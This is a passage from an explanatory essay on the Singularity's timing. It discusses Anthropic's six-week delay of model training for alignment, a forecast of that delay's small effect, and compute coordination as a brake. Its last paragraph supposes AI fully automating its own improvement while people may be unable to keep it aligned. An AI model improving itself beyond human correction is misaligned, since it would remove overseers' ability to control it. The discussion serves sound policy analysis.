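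Progress is uneven today, but the end could still be a single event. A superintelligent machine might design safer drugs that need shorter trials, or robots that build chip factories in weeks. Fields that now seem decades apart could then change within five years of one another, and historians could reasonably call that one event. So far, though, AI has advanced fastest in fields where results can be checked quickly and cheaply, and superintelligence would not automatically make a patient's body respond faster to a drug.

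### A six-week delay

People may be able to change at least the timing of a Singularity. A small test of this began on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour match what its developers intend.

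The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the delay. The estimate comes from a forecasting model, and it can't be checked against what would have happened if Anthropic had not waited. But a small effect is plausible, because Anthropic's competitors have not stopped. Anthropic is also continuing its smaller-scale research and can use what it learns in the model it trains in January.

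This shows that a short, partial pause by one company would have little effect, but it doesn't prove the determinist claim that choices hardly matter. The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so the forecasters think a larger pause could change the date. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also says the company would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated their pace.

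Computing power is the most obvious thing to coordinate. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI fully automates its own improvement and only computing power limits the pace. Anthropic says it is very unsure whether people could keep such systems aligned, and it wants the world to have the option of slowing or pausing development. In that scenario, people who controlled the chip supply could still slow the process after it no longer needed human researchers. The process would also be unlikely to cross its threshold on the same day everywhere, because some companies and countries have far more chips than others.
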